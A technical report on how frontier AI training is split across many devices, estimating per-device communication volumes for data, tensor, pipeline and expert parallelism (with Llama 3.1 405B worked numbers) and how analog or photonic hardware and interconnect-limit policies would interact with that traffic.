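# Communication between devices in frontier AI training on digital, analog and photonic hardware

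## How training is spread over many devices, and what they can compute with

Training fits an AI model to data by adjusting the model's internal numbers in small steps. For the largest models, called frontier models, thousands of processors share this work and must exchange intermediate results throughout. The processors used today are digital. Researchers have also built processors that do arithmetic with analog electronic circuits or with light, but it isn't obvious how much of the traffic between processors would change if such hardware ever trained a frontier model. The answer also matters for policy, because some proposals for governing AI would limit how fast chips can exchange data.

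In this report, a device is one accelerator package, meaning a processor built for the arithmetic of AI training, with its own memory and links to other devices. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). The interconnect is the set of links and switches that carry data between devices. The compute substrate is what a device physically uses to do arithmetic, which can be digital logic, analog electronics or light.

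### One training step

A language model is a long chain of layers. Each layer consists mostly of matrices, which are grids of numbers, and most of its computation is multiplying its input by those matrices. The numbers in the matrices are the model's parameters, or weights. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion of them.

Each training step begins with a batch of text. In the forward pass, every layer multiplies its input by its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. The loss is a single number that measures how far these probabilities are from the actual text.

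The backward pass then runs through the layers in reverse and computes each parameter's gradient, which is how much the loss would change if that parameter went up slightly. This calculation needs the activations from the forward pass, so the devices either keep them in memory or recompute them. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, because each layer has to produce gradients for its own weights and an error signal for the layer before it.

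The weight update comes last. Suppose a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 0.20 and the step size is 0.1. The simplest rule subtracts 0.1 × 0.20 from the weight, leaving 0.48. In practice, developers use rules that also take earlier gradients into account. Adam, a very common one, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square, and uses them to smooth and scale the change. These stored averages are the optimizer state. The next step then starts with the new weights, and a large run repeats the cycle many thousands of times.

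### Why one device is not enough

Memory is one reason to spread training over many devices. In a common arrangement, each parameter needs 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for the gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and Adam's two averages. At 16 bytes each, 405 billion parameters need about 6.5 terabytes, not counting activations. The GPUs that Meta used hold 80 gigabytes each, so it would take 81 of them to store this much.

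Finishing a training run in a reasonable time takes far more devices than holding the model does. According to the research group Epoch AI, the Llama run used around 16,000 GPUs for about two months. The same work would take one GPU about 2,700 years, or 33 years on the 81 GPUs that could barely hold the model. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that training runs rarely last longer than six months, because a developer who waits longer risks finishing with outdated hardware and software and an outdated model. So developers have mostly added devices instead of training for longer. The original Transformer, the 2017 model whose design today's language models descend from, needed 8 GPUs for 12 hours. All else equal, the more devices take part in one run, the more data has to move every second, both inside each device and between devices.

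### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each device or group of devices holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The copies can run their forward and backward passes independently, but the devices have to combine their gradients before the weight update to keep the copies identical.

The operation that does the combining is the all-reduce, which sums values held on many devices and gives every device the result. Take four devices and a toy model with four weights. After the backward pass each device has its own gradients, in whatever units:

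| Device | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum, on every device afterwards | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 |

Device A could collect all the numbers, add them up and send the totals back, but it would have to receive twelve numbers while the others waited. It is better for the devices to pass numbers around a ring, from A to B to C to D and back to A. In the first round, A sends its number for weight 1 to B, which adds its own and gets 3. Meanwhile, B sends its number for weight 2 to C, C sends its number for weight 3 to D, and D sends its number for weight 4 to A. For two more rounds, each device passes on its newest running total, and the next device adds its own number. D then holds the finished sum for weight 1, A for weight 2, B for weight 3 and C for weight 4. Three further rounds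 carry these sums around the ring until every device has all four. Each device has received six numbers, and none has held up the others. Each then divides the sums by four to get the average gradients (1, 2, 3 and 2), so all four copies make the same update.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer across devices. Each device holds a slice of every weight matrix and computes part of each layer's output, and the devices then combine their partial results, often with an all-reduce. They must do this after every one or two matrix multiplications, whereas data parallelism needs only one exchange of gradients per step. Tensor parallelism communicates more often than any other method, and Epoch AI notes that developers use it only over very fast, low-delay links such as NVLink, Nvidia's connection between neighboring GPUs.

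In pipeline parallelism, consecutive layers sit on different devices. Each device passes activations forward to the next one and later passes gradients back, so it exchanges data only with its neighbors in the chain. If a batch travels through the chain in one piece, only one device works at a time. Developers therefore split the batch into smaller pieces and feed them in one after another, which keeps most of the chain busy most of the time.

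In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a routing calculation that takes little compute assigns each piece of text to a few of them. Expert parallelism, which applies only to these models, places different experts on different devices. The activations travel to the devices that hold the chosen experts, and the results travel back and are merged before the next layer begins.

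Large runs combine these methods. Each method's traffic grows at most in proportion to the number of ways it splits the work, while the number of devices is the product of all the splits, so several moderate splits need less communication than one very large one. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained its language model Falcon-180B with 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism, using 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs. Many developers also spread the optimizer state, and sometimes the weights, across the data-parallel copies to save memory. The devices then have to fetch weights from one another as needed, in addition to exchanging gradients and activations.

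None of these descriptions mentions transistors. They concern which numbers have to be where, and when.

### Digital logic, analog memory arrays and photonic processors

A digital device represents each number as a string of bits, and each bit as a voltage that is either clearly high or clearly low. Its logic gates restore the voltage at every stage, so small electrical disturbances don't build up over a long calculation. The weights are stored in memory beside the arithmetic units, and moving them between the two takes time and energy. GPUs are one family of digital devices, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another. In November 2026, Google (2026) published ten results from MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark of training speed, on a mix of its Ironwood TPUs and Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs.

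An analog memory array does multiplication inside the memory. Each cell in a grid stores a weight as a conductance, meaning how easily current flows through it. If two cells on the same wire have conductances of 2 and 3, and the circuit applies voltages of 1 and 2 to them, the currents are 2 and 6, and they add up to 8 on the wire without any logic gates. A full grid multiplies a whole matrix this way in one step. IBM Research built a chip with 64 such arrays, each 256 cells by 256, from phase-change memory, a material whose conductance depends on how crystalline it is. Each array has its own converters, which translate the analog results into digital numbers, and digital pathways connect the arrays. The chip classified small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard test set, with 92.81% accuracy. This was inference, meaning the chip ran an already trained model and did no training itself. The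 64 arrays have about 4.2 million cells in total, so at one weight per cell, it would take almost 100,000 such chips to hold a frontier model like Llama 3.1 405B.

A photonic processor does matrix arithmetic with light. It encodes numbers in light waves and mixes the waves in a mesh of adjustable beamsplitters, whose settings determine the matrix that multiplies the numbers. Nonlinear functions are harder because light beams barely affect one another, and a 2017 chip needed a digital processor to compute them. MIT EECS's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency* describes a newer chip that diverts a little of the light to photodiodes, which turn it into a current that drives the nonlinear function on the chip. The main signal stays optical until the final readout. The researchers ran a three-layer network on the chip in under half a nanosecond.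 They also trained the network there, reaching over 96% accuracy in training tests and over 92% in inference.

News about "photonics" in data centers can mean either photonic processors, which compute with light, or optical links, which only carry data. In an optical link, a transmitter turns bits into changes in a beam of light, a fiber carries the beam, and a receiver turns it back into bits. A cluster of GPUs joined by fiber is therefore still a digital computer in every respect that matters here. A photonic processor could exchange data with its neighbors over ordinary copper wires.

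### What the largest runs use today

The largest training runs all use digital devices. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra came from its largest run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified the hardware as Grace Blackwell and spoke of plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online (PC Gamer, *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*). The PC Gamer article gives 100,000 as the number of server racks, but OpenAI's figure is for GPUs, which would fill about 1,400 racks at 72 per rack. Clusters of this size are outgrowing single buildings. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) describes work by Google, Cisco and Marvell on networks that join data centers in different regions, and lists power, network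 congestion and communication overhead among the constraints.

Companies other than Nvidia, including some outside the United States, also make digital AI chips. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, reportedly runs several clusters of 10,000 chips with no Nvidia parts (James, 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*). The Chinese chips it uses instead are also digital.

Analog and photonic devices have so far trained only much smaller models. The three-layer network on the MIT chip was trained on the photonic hardware itself, but it fits on one chip, so it is not direct evidence of how thousands of such chips would share a model. Any claim about frontier training on analog or photonic hardware is therefore inferred from the mathematics of training and the behavior of small devices.

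### Three meanings of "the same communication"

Whether the exchange between devices would stay the same on a different substrate depends on how it is measured. Communication volume is the number of values a device must receive in a training step. The number of bits also depends on how finely the hardware represents each value. Bandwidth demand, measured in bits per second, depends on the duration of the step as well.

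The number of values a device receives, the number of bits and the bandwidth it needs can change in different directions, so an analog device that receives as many values as a digital one may need very different bandwidth. Suppose a digital device receives a billion values per step at 16 bits each, and a step takes one second. It needs 16 gigabits per second. A hypothetical analog device that takes the same share of the work, but whose signals are precise to only 8 bits, receives the same number of values and half as many bits. If it finishes the step in a tenth of a second, it needs 80 gigabits per second, five times as much as the digital device. If it takes two seconds, it needs only 4 gigabits per second.

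Even the number of values sent between devices can be assumed to stay the same only while the work is divided in the same way. If each new device holds fewer weights, the model has to be spread over more devices, and activations that used to stay inside one package have to cross between packages.

This matters particularly for interconnect limits, which are rules that cap the data rate between devices or groups of devices to prevent or reveal large training runs. Because these limits apply to the links and not the processor, they could still work if processors changed, but only if training still needed similar amounts of traffic and that traffic stayed digital. If a new device could train frontier models with a small fraction of today's traffic, a cap chosen for GPUs would allow the runs it was meant to stop. A cap in bits per second also requires bits that an inspector can count. IBM's chip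 converts its signals to digital form at the edge of every array, while the MIT chip keeps them in light until the readout. If a later design sent that light directly to the next device, it would be much less clear what the cap applied to.

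## How many values each form of parallelism exchanges

The number of values that devices exchange follows from the mathematics of training, so it can be calculated before choosing hardware. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates it to study how large training runs can grow before data movement slows them down. The work is theoretical because a direct test would have taken millions of GPUs. Its traffic formulas still hold because they count the values that have to move, but they leave a gap for mixture-of-experts models that later papers help to fill. The counts below are of values received, and N is the number of parts into which each method splits the work.

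### The cost of a sum that every device needs

In the four-device ring described earlier, each device had gradients for four weights and received six numbers, or 1.5 per weight. In general, each device in an all-reduce over N devices receives 2(N − 1)/N numbers per weight.

No arrangement of messages does better. For a single weight, each device starts with its own number, and all of them must end with the total. Suppose that each message contains one number, the running total that the sender has built up so far. No device can have the full total until each of the other N − 1 devices has sent at least one message. When a device first has the total, only the receiver of the latest message can have it, so the remaining N − 1 devices must each receive at least one more. That makes at least 2(N − 1) messages, or an average of 2(N − 1)/N per device.

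For four devices and four weights, the minimum is 24 messages, and the ring uses 24, six to each device. Sending everything to device A and back also takes 24, with 12 in each direction, so the ring spreads the traffic evenly without reducing the total.

The figure per device grows slowly, from 1.5 for four devices to 1.75 for eight and 1.98 for 128, and never reaches 2.

The ring's first three rounds, called a reduce-scatter, leave each device with one finished sum. The last three, called an all-gather, pass the sums around. The two halves exchange the same number of values, and developers often use them separately.

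### Three sums in every layer

A layer multiplies a matrix of weights by the activations of many tokens (words or word fragments). This multiplication has three dimensions: the inputs per token, the outputs per token and the number of tokens. Training needs three calculations of this size for each matrix, each summing over a different dimension. Each output is a sum over the inputs, each weight's gradient is a sum over the tokens, and each value in the error signal for the previous layer is a sum over the outputs.

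Whichever dimension developers split, exactly one of the three calculations leaves each device with only part of a sum, and the devices need an all-reduce to add the parts together.

| Dimension split N ways | Calculation with partial sums | Values received in total |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Gradients of the weights | 2 × inputs × outputs × (N − 1) |
| Inputs | Outputs of the layer | 2 × outputs × tokens × (N − 1) |
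| Outputs | Error signal for the layer before | 2 × inputs × tokens × (N − 1) |

Splitting the tokens is data parallelism, and splitting the inputs or outputs is tensor parallelism. The computation can be pictured as a block whose three dimensions are the tokens, inputs and outputs, with each device taking a brick cut from it. A device's arithmetic is proportional to the volume of its brick, and its traffic is roughly proportional to the surface area, so for a given number of devices, cube-shaped bricks need the least communication.

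In **data parallelism**, every copy of the model finishes the backward pass with one gradient for each of its P parameters. To synchronize these gradients, each of the N copies receives 2P(N − 1)/N values, for a total of 2P(N − 1). This doesn't depend on the number of tokens, so a copy that processes a million tokens before synchronizing receives no more values than one that processes a thousand. This favors very large batches, but past a certain point the gradient is already accurate and more tokens per step bring little benefit.

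The total is the same when the copies divide the optimizer state among themselves. They pause the all-reduce halfway, when each copy has the summed gradients for its own share of the parameters, and each updates only that share. The second half of the all-reduce then distributes the new weights instead of the summed gradients. Some developers divide the weights too, so each copy discards most of them after the forward pass and fetches them again for the backward pass. This extra all-gather raises the total to 3P(N − 1).

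**Tensor parallelism.** The feed-forward part of a layer has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The first matrix widens each token's vector from d values to a larger number f, and the second narrows it back to d. The usual way to split them across devices, described in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), is to divide the first matrix by its outputs and the second by its inputs. Each device then has complete values for its share of the f intermediate results and can apply the nonlinear function without first exchanging values with other devices.

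If the first split went the other way, the devices would have to add their partial results together before applying the function. For example, if the function replaces negative numbers with zero and two devices hold partial results of −3 and 5, applying it to their total gives 2, but applying it to each part before adding gives 0 + 5 = 5. This constraint holds on any hardware because it comes from the function itself.

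With the usual split, the feed-forward part of a layer needs only one all-reduce in the forward pass, of d values per token at the end of that part, and another in the backward pass. The attention part, which relates tokens to one another, needs the same two. For a batch of b tokens, these four all-reduces add up to 8bd(N − 1) values per layer, or 8bd(N − 1)/N per device. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula gives half as much because their simplified model merges attention into the feed-forward part and so needs only two all-reduces. Most Transformers keep the parts separate, so they need four.

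This one-dimensional method scales poorly because each device receives almost the same amount however many devices share the layer. Two-dimensional tensor parallelism cuts each matrix along both sides into roughly square tiles. It adds sums in the middle of the feed-forward part, but each sum involves fewer devices and shorter vectors. In the simplified model, each device receives about 8b√(df/N) values per layer, which falls as N grows. For a layer with d = 16,384 and f = 53,248 on 64 devices, each device receives 64,512 values per token with the one-dimensional split and 25,344 with a grid of 16 by 4. The two-dimensional method needs more separate rounds of communication, each with its own delay, and it offers little benefit for a group of eight devices.

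In **pipeline parallelism**, each token's d activations cross each of the N − 1 boundaries between stages in the forward pass, and the same number of gradients cross in the backward pass. For b tokens, the total is 2bd(N − 1) values, which don't need to be summed between stages.

Developers often accept more traffic than this to reduce idle time. With interleaving, a device might hold layers 1, 2, 9 and 10 instead of layers 1 to 4, so every token passes through the whole chain of devices twice. If each device holds v separate groups of layers, the total becomes 2bd(vN − 1).

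**Expert parallelism.** In the simplified model, each token goes to one expert per layer and then directly to its expert in the next layer. If the experts are spread evenly over N devices, the next expert is on another device with probability (N − 1)/N. For L layers, the expected total is 2bd(L − 1)(N − 1)/N values. This is small, and some of these transfers coincide with moves between pipeline stages that tokens must make anyway.

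Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that these are the only possible methods. A single multiplication has only three dimensions to split. Beyond that, developers can only give different multiplications to different devices, either by layer or by expert. The main addition is some extra communication for attention when the tokens of one document are on several devices.

### What the formulas say about other hardware

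The formulas depend on the model's shape (P, d, f and L), the batch size b, and the number of parts developers split the work into, but not on clock speed, voltage or number format. An analog array or photonic processor that took over a GPU's share of a multiplication would therefore produce the same partial sums and need the same number of values from other devices to complete them.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph draw a similar conclusion in a footnote, where they describe their model and findings as "broadly applicable to other accelerators, and even groups of accelerators". They do not test this claim, and they simulate only Nvidia hardware. The claim is still convincing for the traffic formulas, because the argument about sums does not depend on how a device adds.

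Other digital devices also provide some support for this accounting. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, which works through examples on Google's TPUs, gives the same accounting for data and tensor parallelism. Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, applied the model to a gaming GPU from around 2012 with 3 gigabytes of memory. They changed the hardware specifications, some of which they had to guess, but kept the rules for traffic. They estimated from the simulation that 16 million of these GPUs could have trained a model as big as GPT-4 in three months, using 1,024-way data, 32-way pipeline and 512-way tensor parallelism. Neither case involves analog or photonic hardware, so extending the accounting to those devices still relies on the derivation.

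Hardware affects the traffic indirectly, through the number of devices. Suppose a developer keeps the model and batch the same but uses 16 times as many devices. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas, the developer keeps network traffic lowest by doubling the data-parallel copies, doubling the pipeline stages and quadrupling the tensor split. Total traffic then roughly doubles. Each device receives about an eighth as much data as before but does only a sixteenth of the arithmetic, so it needs about twice as much communication per multiplication. Hardware whose devices each did less work would need more devices, which would tend to increase communication per multiplication in the same way.

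### The numbers for a 405-billion-parameter model

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives enough detail to calculate the traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers and a width d of 16,384. For most of the training, Meta could spread the model over 16,384 GPUs, with 8-way tensor, 16-way pipeline and 128-way data parallelism. Each of the 128 copies processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, which is 131,072 tokens per copy and about 16.8 million in total. *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a later Meta paper, gives the same configuration.

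Tensor parallelism accounts for most of the values exchanged. Each all-reduce covers 131,072 × 16,384 values, or 2.15 billion. With eight devices in the group, each device receives 1.75 times that number, or 3.76 billion. Each layer requires four all-reduces, so a device receives 15 billion values per layer. The 126 layers are spread over 16 stages, an average of 7.875 per device, so each device receives about 118 billion values per step.

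Chu and colleagues instead describe four gathers and scatters per layer, two around attention and two around the feed-forward part. Each exchanges half as many values as an all-reduce. If the backward pass repeats them, as it normally does in this method, the total is again equivalent to four all-reduces per layer.

For data parallelism, each device holds 405 billion ÷ (8 × 16) = 3.16 billion parameters. With 128 copies of the model, each device receives 1.98 values per parameter it holds, or 6.3 billion in total. Meta kept the weights in place after the forward pass, so devices did not have to gather them again for the backward pass, which would have added half as much again.

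The pipeline figure is less certain. Without interleaving, the formula gives 2bd × 15 for the whole cluster, or 0.5 billion per device. This assumes that each of the eight devices in a tensor-parallel group receives a different eighth of the activations from the previous stage. If each device received all of them, the figure would be 4 billion per device.

Meta did use interleaving, however. It removed one layer from each end of the model, which left only the embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors, in the first group of layers. An ordinary group must therefore have contained one layer, so each device held eight groups. Without duplicate sending, each device receives 4.3 billion values; with it, each would receive 34 billion. Chu and colleagues describe the data-parallel volume as comparable to the pipeline volume, which fits 4.3 billion much better.

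| Method | Values received per device per step | Main route |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 118 billion | Between the 8 GPUs of one server |
| Data parallelism | 6.3 billion | Between servers |
| Pipeline parallelism | 0.5 to 4.3 billion | Between servers |

More than 90% of the traffic therefore stays within the server. The network between servers delivers about 7 to 11 billion values to each device per step, and a limit on links between servers would affect only this traffic.

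The same paper also lists a configuration with 8,192 GPUs. The model, the batch and the splits within each copy are the same, but there are 64 copies instead of 128, so each copy processes twice as many tokens. Pipeline traffic per device doubles, as does tensor-parallel traffic, which reaches 237 billion values. Data-parallel traffic stays at about 6.2 billion. Halving the number of devices thus nearly doubles the number of values each one must receive in a step, though the step also takes longer.

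Near the end of training, Meta lengthened the sequences to 131,072 tokens and split each one over 16 devices. Attention compares tokens across the whole sequence, so these devices must exchange two sets of intermediate results, called keys and values. In Llama 3 these sets are small, together containing 2,048 numbers per token in each layer. By the same kind of calculation, the exchange adds roughly 8 billion numbers per device in a step, which is noticeable compared with the pipeline traffic but small compared with the 118 billion for tensor parallelism.

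### Mixture-of-experts models

Llama 3 has no experts, while many newer models use several per token. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula allows only one expert per token. They treat the use of several as an extension of tensor parallelism and don't model it separately.

In such a model, every layer with experts needs two exchanges, a dispatch to the experts and a combine that brings the results back. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) counts 116 exchanges in one forward pass at the scale of DeepSeek-V3, which has 58 such layers. The backward pass adds another 116.

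According to *Piper* (2026), if each token goes to k experts, the dispatch moves kd values per token, and a fraction (N − 1)/N of them go to another device. The combine moves the same amount back. With the backward pass included, the total is 4kd(N − 1)/N per token and layer. When k is 8 and N is large, this is close to 32d, or 16 times what the one-expert model predicts. Eight-way tensor parallelism moves 56d per token and layer across its group, so expert traffic can be of the same order. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), which describes another Chinese model, states that communication between devices dominates training time in mixture-of-experts models.

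The 4kd formula overestimates the traffic in a well-designed system, because several of a token's experts often sit on the same device. *Communication-Aware Placement and Pruning for Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Inference* (2026) explains that existing systems typically send one copy of the token to each device it has to visit. The device adds up its experts' results before returning them. If a token's eight experts sit on four devices, this halves the traffic. The paper is about running trained models, but the forward pass in training routes tokens in the same way.

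Changing the layout can save more. TeleChat3's developers replaced a single exchange among all devices with one between machines followed by one within each machine, and training throughput rose by about 15% with the experts split 16 ways. In *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), keeping each group of experts local reduced the data a GPU sends over the forward and backward passes from 928 to 144 mebibytes.

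According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, only a change of parallelism strategy can reduce the volume. The savings above mostly fit that claim, since placing the experts is part of how developers divide the work. But N alone no longer determines the traffic. In the layout with more traffic of the two in *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts*, the volume also depends on which experts the router picks, so nobody can know it exactly before the step runs.

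Experts also change data parallelism. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) points out that an expert's gradients need to be summed only across the copies of that expert. All the data-parallel groups still combine their gradients for attention, because every token uses it. A device still receives just under two values for each parameter it holds, or fewer if the expert has only a few copies.

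### What the count takes for granted

These results assume the training cycle described earlier, synchronous gradient descent by backpropagation. Copies that synchronize rarely would exchange far less, and devices that used a different learning rule might too. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph acknowledge that the range of possible new algorithms "precludes any watertight guarantees".

The results also assume exact sums, in which every device's contribution counts in full, so the proof doesn't cover a developer who sends only the largest gradients. Digital hardware meets this assumption only approximately, because it rounds numbers, and adding rounded numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Chu and colleagues report that this prevents parallel training from matching a sequential run bit for bit. Meta used a more precise number format for summing gradients than for most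 of the model's computation. More noise in an analog device's partial sums would not change the number of values exchanged, but it might affect how well the model learns.

The proof for the all-reduce also requires each message to contain one partial sum in one word (the unit in which the hardware stores a number). This rules out packing several gradients into a single word, but it doesn't fix the number of bits in that word.

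Network switches that can add numbers offer one way around the minimum without a new learning method. Each device sends its number to the switch once, and the switch sums the numbers and sends the total to each device once. A device then receives one value per sum instead of almost two, so the saving approaches half for large groups. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph mention this option and cite a 2016 design called SHArP. In the Llama example, using such switches for every all-reduce would lower the tensor-parallel figure from 118 to 68 billion values per device and the data-parallel figure from 6.3 to 3.2 billion. Pipeline traffic would stay the same, because it involves no sums.

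Most of this saving comes from moving incoming traffic from the devices to the switch. For each sum, a single switch receives N values and each of the N devices receives one. The network therefore delivers 2N values in total, slightly more than the 2(N − 1) in the ring, even though each device receives close to half as many. Existing switches read and add the values with digital logic, so devices that compute with analog circuits or light could use these switches only after converting their results to a digital format.

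## How number format, speed and memory turn values into bandwidth

A simple formula turns these counts of values into a demand on the links:

**bandwidth demand = values received per step × bits per value ÷ step time**

Training Llama 3.1 405B took about six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and four in the backward pass. With 405 billion parameters and 16.8 million tokens per step, each step required 4.1 × 10^19 operations, or 2.5 × 10^15 for each of the 16,384 GPUs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, each GPU sustained 400 trillion operations per second, so a step took about 6.2 seconds. In that time, each GPU received 118 billion values for tensor parallelism, which at 2 bytes each comes to 38 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

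Data parallelism, with 6.3 billion values, needs only 2 GB/s at the same precision. Meta summed its gradients in a 4-byte format, which raises the figure to 3 GB/s if the updated weights are sent in a 2-byte format. Pipeline parallelism adds 0.2 to 1.4 GB/s.

In Meta's configuration with 8,192 GPUs, each device received twice as many values for tensor parallelism, but a step took 11.6 seconds. Each device therefore needed almost the same bandwidth, 41 GB/s.

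### Faster arithmetic

These figures are averages over a whole step, and real links must be faster because devices often can't continue until the data arrives. Meta used Nvidia's H100 GPUs, each of which can receive about 450 GB/s over NVLink. At that rate, the tensor-parallel traffic of one step takes at least 0.53 seconds. Over the network between servers, which runs at 50 GB/s (400 gigabits per second), it would take 4.7 seconds, or three quarters of the step, so tensor parallelism stays inside the server.

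Data parallelism is much less demanding, because devices can fetch weights and sum gradients while other calculations continue. Meta's network reflects this. Within a group of 3,072 GPUs, every GPU can use its full 50 GB/s at once, but the links between groups provide only a seventh of that, about 7 GB/s per GPU.

If a new core did the same arithmetic ten times faster, the devices would exchange the same values in a tenth of the time. The average demand would rise to 380 GB/s for tensor parallelism and 30 GB/s for data parallelism. The H100's NVLink could just about supply 380 GB/s, but the core would have to wait unless data flowed almost constantly.

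If communication and arithmetic don't overlap, the original step spends 0.53 seconds on tensor-parallel traffic and about 5.7 seconds on everything else. If everything else counts as arithmetic, the core that is ten times faster cuts the step to 1.1 seconds, a speedup of less than six times. Even infinitely fast arithmetic would make the step only about 12 times faster. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part took.

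Overlapping communication with arithmetic reduces the time lost to communication. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) describes a ByteDance system that cuts matrix multiplications into tiles and begins with the tiles whose data is already on the device. This shortened training steps by 7% to 13%. But communication can only overlap with arithmetic that is still running, so faster arithmetic leaves less time for overlap. When ByteDance's engineers switched to 8-bit arithmetic, the calculations took less time and communication took up a larger share of the step.

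A useful measure of this balance is the number of operations a device can do for each byte its links can carry. The figures below for the A100, H800 and H20 come from *MegaScale-MoE*, and those for the H100 and Blackwell come from Nvidia's specifications. All the figures use peak 16-bit arithmetic speeds and count NVLink traffic in both directions.

| GPU | Trillion operations per second | NVLink, GB/s | Operations per byte |
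|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 600 | 520 |
| H100 | 989 | 900 | 1,100 |
| H800 (made for China) | 989 | 400 | 2,470 |
| H20 (made for China) | 148 | 900 | 160 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 2,500 | 1,800 | 1,390 |

The GB200 does 4-bit arithmetic four times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, which raises its ratio to about 5,600. This ratio is already rising in digital chips, and a fast analog or photonic core would raise it much further.

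Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use the same ratio to calculate how large a piece of a weight matrix each device should hold. If the piece is a square with side d, the arithmetic grows with d² but the traffic only with d, so larger pieces need less communication per operation. In their model, arithmetic and communication take equally long when d = 4C/3B, where C is the number of multiply-accumulates (one multiplication and one addition) the device does per second and B is the number of values it can receive per second.

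For a server of eight H100s, treated as one device on the slower network, d is about 26,400. If arithmetic were ten times faster and the network stayed the same, d would be ten times larger, and a d × d matrix would contain 70 billion weights, compared with 872 million in Llama's largest layer matrices.

Faster arithmetic can therefore reduce the size of the largest run that keeps its devices busy. When the weights stay on the chip and bandwidth is the only constraint, the compute of that run is proportional to B⁴/C² in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas. Making arithmetic ten times faster then lowers the limit a hundredfold, while making the links ten times faster as well raises it to a hundred times its original level. Developers could exceed the limit, but their devices would spend more time idle. Epoch AI found a similar effect in digital chips, with a lower limit for the H100 than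 for the older A100 because memory and link speeds had not kept up with arithmetic.

### Smaller memories

To keep its arithmetic units busy, an H100 must do about 300 8-bit multiply-accumulates for every byte it reads from memory. An analog memory array avoids these reads, but it can hold only as many weights as it has cells. A photonic processor could load new weights into its mesh from ordinary memory, so it would have this limit only if reloading were too slow.

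In the Llama run, each GPU held 3.16 billion weights. An analog package with 395 million cells, about 94 times as many as IBM's chip, would hold only an eighth of that, so each copy of the model would need eight times as many devices. If the developer split the layers further to use the extra devices, each device would do less arithmetic but receive slightly more data.

| Tensor-parallel split | Values received per device | Arithmetic per device | Operations per byte received | Bandwidth at GPU speed |
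|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-way | 118 billion | 1 | 10,500 | 38 GB/s |
| 16-way | 127 billion | 1/2 | 4,900 | 82 GB/s |
| 64-way | 133 billion | 1/8 | 1,170 | 343 GB/s |

Doubling the split from 8 to 16 devices adds only 7% to the values each device receives but halves its arithmetic, so the bytes per operation slightly more than double. With 64 devices, they are nine times as high as with 8, without any increase in the speed of each device. The two-dimensional split described earlier would cut the 64-way traffic in the feed-forward part of each layer by about 60%.

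The developer could also lengthen the pipeline to one layer per stage. With the 8-way split unchanged, each package would hold about 400 million weights. It would receive an eighth of the original tensor-parallel traffic and do an eighth of the arithmetic, so the bandwidth demand would stay near 38 GB/s.

But a long pipeline takes time to fill and empty. With p stages and m pieces of work, a simple schedule leaves devices idle for a fraction (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the time. For 126 stages and the 16 sequences that each copy processed in the Llama run, that is 89%. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a schedule that removes the idle time if there are at least 2p − 1 pieces, which is 251 here. The full batch has 2,048 sequences, enough for eight copies with at least 251 each. The run would then use 8,064 packages, and at GPU speed each step would take about twice as long as Meta's.

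Smaller memories thus require more bandwidth, leave devices idle for longer or lengthen the run, depending on how the developer divides the work. Once each stage holds a single layer, shrinking the memory further means splitting layers. A chip like IBM's, with 4.2 million cells, could hold a square of weights 2,048 on a side. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, a chip of that size working at the speed of Meta's GPUs would need to receive about 130 billion values per second, or 260 GB/s at 2 bytes each.

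### Four-bit arithmetic

Training mostly uses floating-point numbers, which divide their bits among a sign, an exponent that sets the scale and a fraction that sets the precision. The common formats have 32 bits (FP32), 16 (BF16), 8 (FP8) or 4 (FP4). In the usual FP4 format, the only possible magnitudes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, gives each block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor so that they fit this range. The scale factors bring the total to 4.5 bits per value, according to *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026).

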